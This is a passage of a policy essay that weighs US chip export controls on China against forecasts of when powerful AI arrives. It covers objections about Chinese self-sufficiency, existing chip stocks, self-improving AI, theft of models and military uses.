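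Whether a control is worthwhile depends on its benefit and cost as well as these probabilities. If there is an 18% chance that a new control will matter, its benefit in that case must be at least five and a half times its cost. At 85%, the benefit need only be about 1.2 times the cost. Someone who agrees with Toner that AGI would transform the international order could easily believe the benefit meets the higher threshold. The benefit also depends on how much computing power the control takes away from China, which Allen was estimating when he imagined a world without controls. Real controls strengthen and weaken gradually, so the boundaries at L and E are less sharp than in the example.

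### Objections to the argument from dates

One objection is that controls cause China to build its own chip industry sooner, which makes E smaller. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) includes this objection in its summary of the case for selling chips. Suppose controls move China's self-sufficiency from 2035 to 2032. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 loses nothing, but someone who expects it in 2034 might prefer to sell chips now, keep China dependent on them, and cut off the supply shortly before then.

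Amodei replies, much as Matt Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that China will develop its own industry anyway. History partly supports them. Lee and Thompson write in their case against sales that China has spent more than $200 billion on chipmaking since 2014, eight years before the large American controls. Even in their case for sales, they concede that Beijing does not want its companies to rely on American chips.

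A second difficulty is that China's existing chips will keep working, which matters most if powerful AI is close. Suppose Chinese companies own half the chips they need to build a leading model, and the number needed doubles every year. If they could get no more, they would have a quarter of what they needed after one year and a sixteenth after three. The existing stock would seriously weaken the controls if powerful AI arrived in 2027, but only slightly if it arrived in 2030.

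A shortage of chips may matter less if AI can improve itself without more of them, which is also the scenario that makes AGI seem closest. Erdil doubts that this can happen, but the AI Futures Project takes the possibility seriously. Erdil described a case in which better software produces ten years of progress in six months on the same hardware. China's existing chips might then be enough if its developers made the same discoveries or stole them.

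Some critics doubt that a lead in AI would be worth much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and whether the United States would still control AI that powerful. Lee and Thompson make a commercial version of this objection, arguing that AI is more like electricity than a "machine god". Their version is close to Brad Smith's argument from market share.

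Amodei has two replies. The first is that a lead in self-improving AI may keep growing, as Dmitri Alperovitch also told the Select Committee. METR's findings make this more plausible, but they concern only one company's speed and do not show that its rivals fall permanently behind. The second is that even if the lead is temporary, democratic countries could use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. In September Amodei wrote that even a year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety. This is a good argument for a short delay, but it depends on American companies slowing down, which chip controls do not make them do.

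The controls could also matter less if China steals American AI models or research. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks China could steal a superintelligence while American companies are still developing it (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

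Supporters of controls can answer that a thief still needs chips to run many copies of a stolen model or to train one with a stolen method. So theft weakens the controls without making them useless. But a government that expects powerful AI in 2027 should worry at least as much about security at AI companies as about chips, because chip controls take years to build a lead in models and one theft could erase it.

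The last objection is that military uses justify the controls whenever AGI arrives, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't matter. Lee and Thompson compare chips to fighter jets, as Pottinger did, and note that armed forces already use AI to find targets, spy and defend against attacks. Thomas Mahnken also supported slowing China down without relying on a date, and Amodei says he would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further away.

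This objection is largely right about whether to have any controls at all, but it is less helpful in deciding how strict they should be. An army can run many of today's military systems on a modest number of chips, which smugglers can probably supply, so controls may not stop those uses. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chips from Chinese companies has a much greater effect on what models they can train over the next few years, and the value of restricting that training depends heavily on how capable those models would be.
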